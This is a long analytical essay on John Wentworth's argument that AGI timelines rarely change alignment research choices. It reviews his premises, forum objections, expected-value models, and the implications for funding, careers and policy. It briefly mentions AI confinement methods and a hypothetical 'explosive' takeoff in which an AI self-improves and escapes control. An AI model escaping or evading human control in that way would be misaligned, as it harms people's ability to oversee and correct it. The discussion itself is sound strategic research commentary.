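# Wentworth's argument that AGI timelines barely matter for alignment research choices

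## The argument as Wentworth made it in 2021 and 2022

People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence put a good deal of effort into forecasting when it will match human ability across the board. In August 2022 John Wentworth argued that technical researchers working on those risks can mostly ignore the date. His post, *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), is about 400 words long and appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of this field publishes. He thought the date might matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but that it should rarely change what a researcher works on unless it is very close.

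Wentworth wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that he left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first research grant about a year later. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the interviewer Daniel Filan introduced him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction, which roughly means describing mathematically how a mind or a neural network reduces a detailed world to concepts such as "tree". He was still working on abstraction in 2025, when he and Lorell proved in *Natural Latents* conditions under which one agent's concepts translate into another's.

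AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Timelines are estimates of the year in which AGI first arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Under the definition on LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page, AI also becomes capable enough to control the fate of civilization in this period. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, has published a definition of takeoff speed as the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Speed is separate from the date of takeoff, since that interval could be short in 2030 or long in 2090. Wentworth opened his post by setting speed aside.

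### Why he set the date aside in "The Plan"

Wentworth had published a short version of the argument eight months earlier, on 10 December 2021, in *The Plan* (2021), a question-and-answer overview of his research priorities. He has updated it yearly through *The Plan − 2025 Update*. He planned to resolve the basic confusions about agency (what it is for a system to have goals and a model of the world) and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, which he described as a gut estimate, but he would not change strategy much unless timelines shortened to around 18 to 24 months.

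That is how long he expected it to take to "slap something together" from the best understanding available. His actual estimate was less than 12 months, but he padded it for overoptimistic planning, safety margins and a little iteration. He did not expect to solve alignment in two years, but he expected partial progress on the fundamentals to be worth far more than the same effort spent on anything else, even if time ran out before anyone finished.

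Wentworth argued that researchers must understand the goal of alignment well enough to recognize progress before they can reach it by trial and error. Most engineering improves by measuring how well existing systems behave, changing something, and measuring again. Researchers can find proxies for alignment to measure, but he did not expect improving them to bring anyone meaningfully closer to an aligned AGI, just as no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders would get someone to the moon.

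He made the case at more length a week after the timelines post, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. Wentworth thought reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behavior and training favors what they rate highly, has the same defect, because it fixes some faults and makes the remaining ones harder to see. A commenter objected that he had treated iteration as something that either works or fails, when a technique might make a borderline case safe. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible faults anyway, because customers complain about them, so an alignment researcher who does the same adds little. He also put the probability that reliance on iteration fails for AGI close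 to 1. His point about companies is persuasive, but his near-certainty is much harder to accept. He said it rests mainly on analogies like the one about the executive, and the commenter noted that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a passage that is one of its chief supports, thinks the effect is far less important.

Wentworth still saw value in building things. In *The Plan* he credited failed attempts to make amplifiers with the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and described his own goal as a "thermometer of abstraction", a device for reliably measuring which concepts a system uses. He wrote that if he learned AGI was two years off, he would spend a few more months making his algorithms for extracting abstractions efficient, then mainly apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. So even at the edge of his threshold, his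 work for the first few months would be similar to what he was already doing.

### The August 2022 post

The post turns this personal policy into a general rule. Wentworth wrote that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months to implement the best current alignment idea, do some basic tests and deploy it. He suspected that the true figure was under 6 months but again allowed for overoptimistic planning. Commenters asked where the number came from. Under this rule, if takeoff is further away than the implementation time, researchers should think "long-term" by building better foundational understanding, running whatever experiments improve it most, and searching for better ideas.

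Wentworth added that long-term research need not be conceptual, because one can argue that experiments and engineering feedback are the best way to improve understanding. Training small language models to learn how networks form concepts is therefore long-term work in his sense. Preparing a particular safety method for next year's product counts only if it teaches the field something basic. Without this caveat, the post would be arguing for Wentworth's own, mostly mathematical kind of research, and the argument would be weaker.

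Wentworth set a longer threshold, about 5 years, for recruitment and training. An organization might choose between a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of technical study before making any important progress and an experienced one who can contribute now but is probably near their skill ceiling. Established researchers face a similar choice about how much time to spend mentoring. The date of AGI matters to these choices only if it falls within the few years that such an investment takes to produce results. Wentworth advised investing heavily in recruitment and mentorship if AGI is more than about 5 years away.

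Both thresholds follow from the idea that a forecast can change which option one should choose only when the forecast date is about as near as the options' payoff. This is the basis for his most quoted claim, that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years may matter a lot for our chances of survival but doesn't matter for most actual strategic decisions. His own plan is an example. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) he disclosed that he had privately expected the work to take about 8 years, 3 for the core concepts and 5 to make them work in practice. On that schedule, AGI in 5 years would be a disaster and AGI in 30 would leave plenty of slack, but he would have started on the same problem either way.

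Wentworth's original condition, "If AGI takeoff is more than ~18 months out", seems to assume a known date, but nobody knows when takeoff will begin. He clarified in a reply under the post that timelines matter when there is a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff on the order of 18 months. The rule therefore depends on the probability that takeoff begins within the implementation time, and the median date matters only through its effect on that probability. He observed that most people who estimate timelines were very confident that takeoff would not come so soon, which was a fair description in 2022.

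### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument for research choices goes like this:

1. Building, testing and deploying the best available alignment idea takes about 18 months or less.
2. Researchers therefore lose little by postponing that work until there is a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months.
3. Until then, they do more good by improving the field's understanding than by implementing the current best idea.
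4. Takeoff within 18 months is very unlikely.
5. (Unstated) The best long-term project is the same whether AGI is 5 years off or 50.

Conclusion: moving the expected date from 10 years to 30 or 100 should not change what an alignment researcher works on.

Premises 1 to 4 on their own establish only that a researcher should do some long-term project, not which one. That choice could easily depend on when AGI arrives. A program that needs twenty years to produce anything usable is sensible if AGI takes longer than that, but a wasted career if AGI arrives sooner, even if it is still well over 18 months away.

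Wentworth came closest to defending premise 5 two months later, in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). He imagined someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Nobody knows the steps, and the first plans will fail for unforeseen reasons. He advised working on "robust bottlenecks", problems that stand in the way of many different plans, for instance by finding ways to visualize the electric fields and charge densities in odd materials. He then reported a rough test of this advice in his own research. During 2022 he had come to think that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction, might be a better early target than human values. His research agenda stayed basically the same, because both targets require an understanding of abstraction.

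This is decent evidence that his project would still be worth pursuing if the target changed, but much weaker evidence that it would be if the deadline did. A bottleneck common to every plan can still take thirty years to clear, so a researcher who expects AGI in ten years might do better to work on a less important problem that can be solved in three.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the stakes. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Wentworth. Assume that takeoff has the same chance of happening in every year, given that it has not happened yet, and that the median is *m* years away. The chance of getting through *t* years without takeoff is then 2^(−*t*/*m*), so the near-term probability, for an implementation time of 1.5 years, is

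*p* = 1 − 2^(−1.5/*m*).

Suppose a researcher is choosing between implementing the current best idea and doing long-term research. Implementation is worth *a* if takeoff is near and nothing otherwise. Research is worth *r* if takeoff is not near and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that takeoff is near, implementation has the higher expected value when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*, that is, when *p* exceeds *r*/(*a* + *r*). This threshold is 20% if implementing in time is worth four times as much as research (*a* = 4*r*), and about 6% if it is worth fifteen times as much (*a* = 15*r*).

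| Median time to takeoff | Near-term probability | Choice if *a* = 4*r* (bar 20%) | Choice if *a* = 15*r* (bar about 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | research | research |
| 30 years | 3% | research | research |
| 10 years | 10% | research | implement |
| 3 years | 29% | implement | implement |
| 2 years | 41% | implement | implement |

With the 20% bar, Wentworth's claim holds, because medians of 10, 30 and 100 years all lead to the same choice. The choice changes only when the median falls below about 4.7 years. With the 6% bar, it changes at about 16 years, so someone who moves from a 30-year median to a 10-year one ought to change jobs. The claim about 30 versus 100 years is the most robust part, because those two medians lead to different choices only if *a* is between about 28 and 96 times *r*.

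The model also reproduces an answer he gave in the comments. Asked what would follow if implementation took five years, he said he would probably care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but still mostly not about the difference between 30 and 100. Replacing 1.5 with 5 in the formula gives probabilities of 29%, 11% and 3% for the three medians, so only the 10-year median puts the probability above the 20% bar for implementation.

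In a comment under the 2022 update, Wentworth put 20 to 30% on timelines of about five years, with the median further out. If the yearly chance is constant, his earlier median of 10 to 15 years implies nearly the same five-year figure and a 7 to 10% chance within 18 months. His real 18-month number was probably lower, because he thought deep learning needed one more advance on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and recalled that transformers took two to three years to produce impressive results. Even at 7 to 10%, his choice of research was right as long as *a* was less than roughly 9 to 14 times *r*. He had reason to think it was, because he expected little from anything built on what was understood at the time. A reader who thinks that existing methods, applied in time, would prevent a large share of the danger should set *a* higher, and for that reader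 a 10-year median may already be short enough to change the choice of research.

Correcting two simplifications would move the bar for switching to implementation in opposite directions. Research is probably worth something even if takeoff is near, as Wentworth insisted, which raises the bar. But people learn from implementation, so the bar is lowered by the value it probably has even if takeoff is far off.

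The model also includes only one kind of research, so it assumes premise 5. Without that premise, a researcher might have to choose between a three-year project and a ten-year project worth 1.4 times as much, where neither is useful until it is finished. If the median timeline is 10 years, the short project has an 81% chance of finishing before takeoff and the long one has a 50% chance, so the short one has the higher expected value. If the median is 30 years, the chances are 93% and 79%, and the long one has the higher expected value. The better choice therefore depends on the median, even though both medians are far beyond 18 months. Wentworth's argument avoids this result only if long projects produce useful results along the way, as he expected his work on abstraction to do.

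## The first objections, on how research is chosen

Wentworth expected a lot of obvious objections to his post and promised to answer them in the comments. The highest-rated objection came from Daniel Paleka, a machine learning researcher. He thought the first dangerous models are much more likely to look like current ones if AGI is less than 10 years away than if it is 10 to 30 years away. A researcher who expects this resemblance has good reason to study today's models in detail, but doing so may waste the time of one who doesn't.

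### Whether AGI will resemble current models

Paleka's example was interpretability research on transformers, which he thought might fail completely on another architecture for reasons unrelated to deception. He thought only one insight from the AI company Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers might carry over. It came from the discussion of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

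Wentworth agreed that the architecture question is highly relevant, and thought that gathering evidence on it is the main way work on timelines provides value. But he considered it separate from the question of the date, and said most forecasters would do more useful work if they asked directly which architecture will take off first, or what properties it will have. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warned that strong evidence about which architecture will get to AGI first would also help the companies trying to build it, much more than a forecast that gives only a year.

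Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, defended using timelines to choose research. If AGI is close, he expects it to look like deep learning and transformers, and if it is far off, there may be time for someone to invent another architecture that reaches AGI first. Wentworth agreed that the two are correlated, but said that the architecture influences the date, not the reverse. He gave much the same answer to a user, Jack R, who asked whether timelines shouldn't change one's view of takeoff speed. Wentworth wrote that some underlying facts affect both timelines and takeoff speed, so one should ask about those facts or about takeoff speed itself.

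The causal point fails as an answer to Paleka because a forecast can inform a choice without causing anything. Doctors often use forecasts this way. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend clinical models that predict a patient's risk from factors that may or may not cause the illness, since the aim is to estimate a probability, not to find out what would change it. An alignment researcher can use a forecast of AGI's arrival in the same way. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she gives current architectures an 80% chance of coming first if AGI arrives within 10 years and a 30% chance if it arrives later. If her probability of AGI within 10 years rises from 20% to 70%, her probability that current architectures come first should rise from 40% to 65%.

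That could be enough to change her project, even by Wentworth's standards. In the comments on his later post *So you want to make marginal progress* (2025), someone defended betting on one route to a solution when it has a 65% chance of being the right one. Wentworth agreed that anyone who can narrow things down that far is "good", and said the hard case is when nobody knows what the options are.

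His reply is stronger as a claim about efficiency. Forecast dates move for many reasons unrelated to architecture, such as a forecaster adopting a looser definition of AGI. Asking about the architecture directly avoids that noise, and a researcher who knew the answer would learn nothing more from the date about whether her tools will work. This is good advice for someone deciding what to forecast. It is less relevant to someone reading another person's forecast, since she can use it without having to make it herself.

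Jermyn also gave an example in which a change in timelines changes which architecture he expects. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips, his timelines would get much longer. He would then expect researchers to have time to discover architectures that are more efficient in theory but nowhere near usable today, so he would bet against deep learning. Wentworth had already said he would probably accept a narrower version of this argument, in which how long the current architecture takes to reach takeoff helps determine whether another one overtakes it.

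This concession matters more than the exchange suggests. Let *C* be the year current architectures would reach AGI, and *N* the year some new architecture would. AGI arrives in the earlier of the two years, and which year is earlier also determines which architecture wins. Losing chips delays *C* a lot and *N* perhaps less. So someone who asks directly which architecture will come first still has to estimate *C* and *N*, which are both timelines.

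*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) partly tests Paleka's worry about transformers. It tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models that carry a compressed memory of the text forward, whereas a transformer looks back at all of it. Most of the methods worked. Simple probes could still read the correct answer from Mamba's internal activity after the researchers had trained it to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Steering the models by adding a vector to their activations had a modest effect, changing the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. But these architectures are closely related to the transformer. One of the three methods depends only on a way of connecting layers that all of them share, so its success is little evidence that it would work on a design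 without those connections.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers have adapted several techniques to such models "with varying success". They list superposition in recurrent memory among the questions that transformer studies have not addressed, so even the one insight that Paleka singled out may not apply there. They also describe a problem in transformers with "mixture-of-experts" layers, which send each input through a few of many small subnetworks. Many current language models have this design. A standard way to find out what an activation does is to replace it and observe the output, but in these models the replacement can also change which subnetworks the later layers select, and the two effects are hard to separate. Paleka was right that architecture affects what this research is worth, although complete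 failure looks unlikely for designs similar to the transformer. The mixture-of-experts case also supports Wentworth's advice, because an interpretability researcher could not have learned from any forecast of AGI's date to prepare for it.

### Research that takes years to pay off

A user called sudo objected to the unstated premise that the best long-term project is the same whether AGI is 5 or 50 years away. Sudo wrote that some alignment work, such as defining agency, has a large expected benefit but takes a long time. Other work brings a small benefit soon, such as better methods of confining an AI, which "just might buy us a few weeks". Sudo concluded that many ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines, and that the advice to develop better ideas is too vague to act on. Sudo drew an analogy to self-driving cars, where a team that wants an impressive demo soon will use special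 road markings and many hand-written rules, while a team that wants to solve driving in general will train a single system end to end.

Wentworth replied that he mostly disagreed and that this was a crux, a point on which his conclusion depends. He expected the foundational progress that matters to come mostly from "convergent subproblems", which he called "robust bottlenecks" in his later post. Each advance on one of them opens up new strategies, so it probably yields something useful along the way. His example was his own work on abstraction, which grew out of theoretical questions about agents. That work led to the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds form the same high-level concepts. The hypothesis might also help with nearer-term projects, such as building interpretability tools or "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of a trained AI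 that searches for ways to reach a goal and pointing it at a better goal.

In *So you want to make marginal progress*, he illustrated the idea with friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before anyone has chosen the main road. One finds a gas station on the coast, which is useless once they settle on the inland highway. Another notices that only a couple of easy passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles and works out the route from each to the hotel, which helps whichever road they take.

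If Wentworth is right about convergent subproblems, his claim supplies most of what the 2022 post lacks. The takeoff date can change the choice between two long-term projects only if one is worth more when takeoff comes early and the other is worth more when it comes late. Partial results make such a reversal in their ranking less likely.

Sudo's confinement techniques could be worth more than a half-finished theory of abstraction for the first several years, even if the theory is worth something throughout. One reader of the road-trip post made a similar case for a "Time Buyer", whose solutions may not generalize to the hardest version of the problem but hold off disaster until somebody solves it. Wentworth can dismiss such work on every timeline only because he also had a low opinion of what anyone can achieve with present understanding. His position is consistent, but a reader who doesn't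 share that opinion can accept everything he says about convergent subproblems and still think that the date matters.

Sudo's example of slow research, defining agency, is also awkward for Wentworth. Wentworth wrote that if work on defining agency doesn't address convergent subproblems, he doubts it is on the right path at all. Yet in a comment under *Specializing in problems we don't understand* (2021), he recalled that looking for shared bottlenecks first led him to abstraction and to embedded agency, a set of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about. So a question about agency can pass his test and still take many years to answer.

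In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth argued that people with different agendas should converge on a real bottleneck over time, and reported that the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had both moved toward the cluster of problems around abstraction within about a year. This is some evidence that abstraction is such a bottleneck, but the two work in a small field and read each other's work, so their moves were not very independent.

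The translation theorems that Wentworth and Lorell later proved apply to agents who already make the same predictions about their environment, and they hold even when their conditions are met only approximately. Whether trained networks meet those conditions is an empirical question. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers some evidence by reexamining the claim that large networks converge on a common model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. It found that the usual similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common, and corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairings of the inputs. Most of the overall convergence disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items are close neighbors. This is encouraging for the natural abstraction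 hypothesis, though agreeing that two things are similar is much weaker than sharing a concept.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, also questioned whether alignment has central bottlenecks. He objected under the road-trip post that many fields, such as medicine and mechanical engineering, advance mostly by small improvements to separate parts. Wentworth answered that those fields have already solved their big central problems. He thought it extremely obvious that AI safety will go through a paradigm change before superintelligence, and he thought they more likely disagreed about whether this will happen before or after AI takes over most of the research. Greenblatt was unsure whether new paradigms would be needed before that handover. If they aren't, work that fits only current methods may stay useful for as long as human researchers are choosing projects.

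*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* (2022), a direct reply to Wentworth, mostly agrees with his thresholds and his point about causes, but concludes that without convergent subproblems, slow research loses value as AGI gets closer. It argues that because there might be as little as five years left, approaches that need many hours of sequential work have a lower expected value. Its main forecast of AGI in 10 years, give or take 5, is close to Wentworth's own, so the two disagree far more about how research produces value than about when AGI will come.

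Vladimir Nesov defends slow research differently in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda has value, because people can use it to direct the AI systems that take over alignment research. One commenter guessed that short timelines still make such work about 10 times less useful, because it takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems. Whatever the right factor, the objection about time is sound, because Nesov shows that unfinished theory has some value without showing that it is more valuable than the alternatives. Wentworth would have trouble relying on Nesov's argument anyway, since he told Greenblatt that handing the whole problem to early AI is "a recipe for slop", by which he means research that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't.

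### Where the 18 months come from

Thane Ruthenis asked for the reasoning behind the 18-month figure. Wentworth answered that this is generally how long relatively complicated software projects take. He added that when one takes longer, either the engineers have run into unsolved fundamental research problems or the organization is dysfunctional. When sudo suggested that this makes 18 months an upper bound, Wentworth agreed.

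He gave no data for the rule, and it is hard to test because anyone who accepts it can reclassify a project that overruns as research. It fits poorly with his own recollection that transformers took two to three years to produce impressive results. Deployment may also take longer than engineering, because an independent researcher has to persuade an AI company to adopt a method. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* proposes a secure environment for testing dangerous models and warns that getting developers to use it consistently may take some time.

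Wentworth could answer that he already recommends working first on any fundamental problems the best current idea would run into. This is a fair reply, but engineers often discover such problems only by trying to build something, so the prospect of fundamental problems is also a reason to start some implementation early.

Implementation time matters because the threshold grows in proportion to it. In the worked model above, with its 20% bar, implementation becomes the better choice when the median time to takeoff is less than about 3.1 times the implementation time. The threshold is 1.6 years if implementation takes 6 months, 4.7 years if it takes 18 months, and 15.5 years if it takes 5 years. Wentworth conceded to sudo that 10 versus 100 years would matter a little in the five-year case. This weakens his argument more than it seems to, because his own median was 10 to 15 years, and in that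 case the model implies he should already have been implementing.

Jack R asked whether Wentworth was assuming that AI would not automate much more of the deployment work before AGI. Wentworth first called this a separate question, then accepted that faster implementation would shorten the period in which timelines matter. That is correct if nothing else changes, but AI that speeds up safety engineering will probably speed up AI development too. The model depends only on the ratio of implementation time to time until takeoff, so if both fall by half, the researcher faces the same choice as before.

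### Preparing before the date is clear

Sudo also asked why we should take the 18-month gap as given, and suggested that reducing it should be a priority if timelines are short. Paying engineers to build the best current alignment idea into production models might be a waste on long timelines but very important on short ones. Wentworth replied with his clarification about a "nontrivial probability" of takeoff, which doesn't answer the question about the gap.

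The objection deserved an answer because shortening the gap between an idea and its implementation also takes time. Suppose a team needs two years to build testing tools and working relationships with AI companies, after which it can implement a new idea in 6 months instead of 18. To benefit from this before takeoff, the team has to start at least two and a half years ahead, when, under Wentworth's rule, everyone would still be doing long-term research. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also finds that timelines make a difference well outside his window. It estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation of AI research is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work favored at the near end and funding at the far end.

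Some of this preparation might qualify as long-term work in Wentworth's sense. Good testing tools would help with whatever alignment idea turns out to be best, like the mountain passes in his road trip. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* makes this case for its testing environment, because people will need one eventually and lose nothing by building it too soon. Integrating one method into one company's current model is much riskier, and sudo was right that the date matters for that work.

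A user called ryan_b took Wentworth's side for a different reason. Even on a five-year timeline, ryan_b did not believe that a researcher would start implementing just because three and a half years had passed since the forecast and implementation takes a year and a half. That would be acting on an old number with no information about causes. A sensible researcher would have based the forecast on particular developments, and would start implementing once those developments looked on track. For ryan_b, strategy therefore depended on the developments rather than the date.

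This is a good rule for keeping forecasters honest, but the decision still depends on the date. "On track" means on track for a certain time, and the researcher has to compare that time with the 18 months that implementation takes. The signs may also come too late. If the first clear one appears a year before takeoff, someone who waits for it will finish six months after takeoff begins. To finish in time, they would have to start while takeoff was still uncertain.

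## Replies about careers, funding, policy and the chance of early AGI

Seven weeks before Wentworth's post, Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, made a similar case about policy in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). He granted that AGI in 1 year and AGI in 100 years call for different actions, but thought most of the right actions stay the same over a more reasonable range of timelines. In his view, regardless of when AGI comes, companies need to assess the risks of their systems more rigorously, competent people need to take jobs in companies and governments, and governments need to start regulating in earnest, all as soon as possible.

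Part of his evidence came from his own job. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare much, because somebody still had to examine each new system, and he thought some of the risks were impossible to anticipate. This is decent evidence that two-year forecasts of particular abilities have limited use, but much weaker evidence about decisions that take decades to show results.

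### How much to spend

Brundage's list of worthwhile actions also leaves open how much money each should get. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that some measures could use up all the money available to effective altruists, a community that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. AI labs or chip production could each absorb tens of billions of dollars a year. If such a measure helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies doubling its funding. Timelines also affect spending on other causes, since a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect is less than half as important if the median date for AGI is 20 years away.

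The earlier model, in which the yearly chance of AGI is constant, shows how large these effects are:

| Median time to AGI | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Chance that a 30-year technology arrives before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 7% | 81% |
| 30 years | 21% | 50% |
| 20 years | 29% | 35% |
| 10 years | 50% | 13% |

A funder who moves from a 100-year median to a 10-year one should therefore value a measure of the first kind about seven times as much, and a 30-year technology less than a sixth as much. Brundage replied that if he rewrote the essay, he would probably mention expensive measures of this kind as a prominent counterexample. But he thought funding a lab might still make sense on longer timelines, because it could shape norms and public attitudes. If funding a lab was a bad idea, he expected the reason to be something other than timelines, such as faster competition.

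The dispute resumed under Wentworth's post, where Zach Stein-Perlman commented that people in policy find timelines quite relevant to their decisions. He warned that some readers would go from believing that timelines mostly don't matter to alignment research to believing that they mostly don't matter to strategy at all. Wentworth had invited this reading by ending his post with a general statement about "most actual strategic decisions". He asked which policy decisions depend on timelines, and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes pointed him to Shulman's comments.

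Wentworth considered the idea of buying all the chips, or the companies that make them. He guessed that if someone bought all the chips, chipmakers would raise prices within months and production within about two years, and that if someone bought the companies, new ones would enter the market within about five years. He had heard that replacing Taiwan's whole semiconductor industry could take decades, but found this unrealistic. He concluded that nobody would seriously consider such a purchase unless AGI was about five years away, though the most ambitious versions might be "slightly more appealing" on a 10-year timeline than on a 30-year one.

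That reasonably extends his rule from how long an option takes to produce results to how long its benefit lasts. But "slightly" understates the effect. If the purchase helps only when AGI arrives within five years, then under the same model it is worth 2.7 times as much with a 10-year median as with a 30-year one. Wentworth's rule works better for researchers than for funders because a researcher usually has to pick one project, and a moderate change in the odds often doesn't change which project is best. A funder divides a budget, so almost any change in the odds should change how the money is divided.

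### Whether to start a career

Wentworth had allowed that recruitment and training depend on timelines of up to about 5 years. A user called jacob_cannell thought this was too short. He argued that people contribute to a technical breakthrough roughly in order of abstraction, with theorists first and research engineers last. He wrote that others had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers built their early aircraft, so by then a new theorist could no longer have influenced the result. In his view, if AGI is less than 10 years away, most of the important theory already exists, and starting a research career that will produce nothing for 5 years is probably unwise. If it is less than 5 years away, he advised researchers to become engineers or to build connections with the people who will matter.

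Suppose training takes five years and the period of influence closes five years before AGI. A new recruit would then be too late if AGI arrives within 10 years, rather than within 5. With Wentworth's median of 10 to 15 years, the chance of being too late rises from 21–29% to 37–50%. This increase is large enough to change some career decisions.

jacob_cannell simplifies the history. The Wrights' gliders produced less lift than published figures had led them to expect, so they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. jacob_cannell was also describing the theory needed to build AGI, whereas Wentworth thinks much of the theory needed to align it doesn't exist yet. But an alignment theorist still has to get results to the team that builds the system, and that team may have settled on a design long before the system is finished. So there is probably a lag, although nobody knows whether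 it is one year or five.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic about slow projects in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He used to think there wasn't time for another one, but he puts only a 1 in 5 chance on AI transforming the world within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so Ord guesses that one that takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect remains the best about half the time after taking timelines into account. He adds that early work on AI safety may be worth more because few people are doing it now, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

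This is a better guide than a fixed threshold for someone choosing a career. A person whose best option is five times better than any other can mostly ignore the difference between 10 and 30 years, but someone with two similar options can't if one of them takes much longer.

Timelines can also determine whether someone enters the field. Ivan Vendrov agreed with Wentworth that people would do better to spend their next hour on questions other than forecasting. But he thought timelines had attracted so much attention because many people use them to decide whether to work on AI safety, and these people far outnumber the alignment researchers choosing between approaches. He added that clear, robust models showing that AGI could come soon have worked well for convincing people.

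Brundage argued in 2022 that forecasts had already done most of this persuading. He later wrote that he had changed his mind, because most policymakers won't act unless they think the situation is urgent. After leaving OpenAI, he suggested in *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)* that failure to appreciate this urgency might be the biggest obstacle to progress on AI safety and policy. His later argument is a good reason to publish credible forecasts, but it doesn't contradict Wentworth's claim about research, because a forecast can persuade a student to join the field without giving anyone already in it a reason to change projects.

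### A small chance of sudden takeoff

*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* shares most of Wentworth's premises but adds a danger that his post doesn't discuss, an "explosive" takeoff in which an AI improves itself using no more computing power than it needs to run and gets out of control within a month or two. It puts the chance of this at roughly 5% in the next five years and perhaps 10% in the five after that. Such a takeoff could start with a project that copies the capabilities of the human brain but not its compassion, or with a small group that stumbles on a much better learning algorithm. The reply therefore favors work that will be ready early, such as its secure testing environment.

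Wentworth's rule is consistent with these numbers. A 5% chance spread evenly over five years is only about 1.5% over the next 18 months. In the earlier worked example, that would justify implementing the best current idea only if doing so in time were worth more than about 64 times as much as long-term research. The case for the testing environment depends more on its needing few resources and being useful with any kind of AI.

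The lack of warning is a more serious problem for Wentworth's rule, which tells researchers to change course when there is a nontrivial chance that takeoff is near. If sudden takeoff is equally likely every year and comes without warning, that chance stays at 1.5% until the day it happens, and nobody following the rule ever changes course. People therefore have to prepare in advance or accept the risk. This makes the expected date matter less, since the case for preparing is the same every year. That case depends on the size of the yearly risk and how much warning people would get.

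A research field can prepare for a small chance of early AGI more easily than a single researcher can. Even a 1.5% risk could justify asking a few people to keep emergency measures ready while most of their colleagues work on theory. Wentworth's rule is advice to individuals, so it doesn't cover how many people should do each kind of work.

### Plans for governments and companies

Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), disagreed directly with Brundage in *AGI Timelines in Governance*. He thought a difference of more than a couple of years should change what people do, and compared AGI in 5 to 10 years with AGI in 15 to 20, divided at 2030. He was 85% confident that if AGI came before 2030, an organization already trying to build it would succeed first. There would be few companies to influence and probably too little time for national policy to help much, so he favored working with those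 companies and recruiting senior researchers or highly motivated young people. If AGI came later, he expected more companies and some governments to be in the race, and China to have a better chance of leading it. That would make it more promising to do general community building, coordinate with governments and build an AI safety community in China.

Campos attached a probability to each recommendation, such as 75% for the view that corporate governance is more promising before 2030. These probabilities are his confidence that a strategy is better on one timeline than on the other, not estimates of how much better it is. He could be 90% confident that a strategy is more promising if AGI arrives later, even if the difference is tiny. A funder can therefore use his list to decide which way to move money, but not how much to move.

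Brundage's later views also show that people can draw opposite conclusions from a short timeline. In *Time's Up for AI Policy* (December 2024), he called it almost certain that companies would build and deploy AI exceeding human performance in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He urged people to influence policy now or within months, and wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. Campos had thought that a short timeline made national policy less promising because governments are slow, so the two disagree mainly about how fast governments can act in an emergency. Congress passed no such law by Brundage's deadline, which is some evidence for Campos's view.

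Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a pattern closer to Wentworth's in *Import AI 405* (2025). Until then he had advocated "no regret" policies, such as independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy and stronger security at AI companies, which he thought would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, when these policies would almost certainly be insufficient. Governments might then need to require testing before release, and companies might need security so strict that it made their employees miserable. Such measures could slow progress and provoke a backlash if the short forecast proved wrong.

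For Clark, as for Wentworth, the difference between 5 and 15 years barely changes the plan, but AGI about two years away would change it a lot. Clark's threshold comes from the downsides of acting too early, rather than from implementation time as Wentworth's does. Clark would find it hard to justify even a law that took only a month to pass if AGI was decades away.

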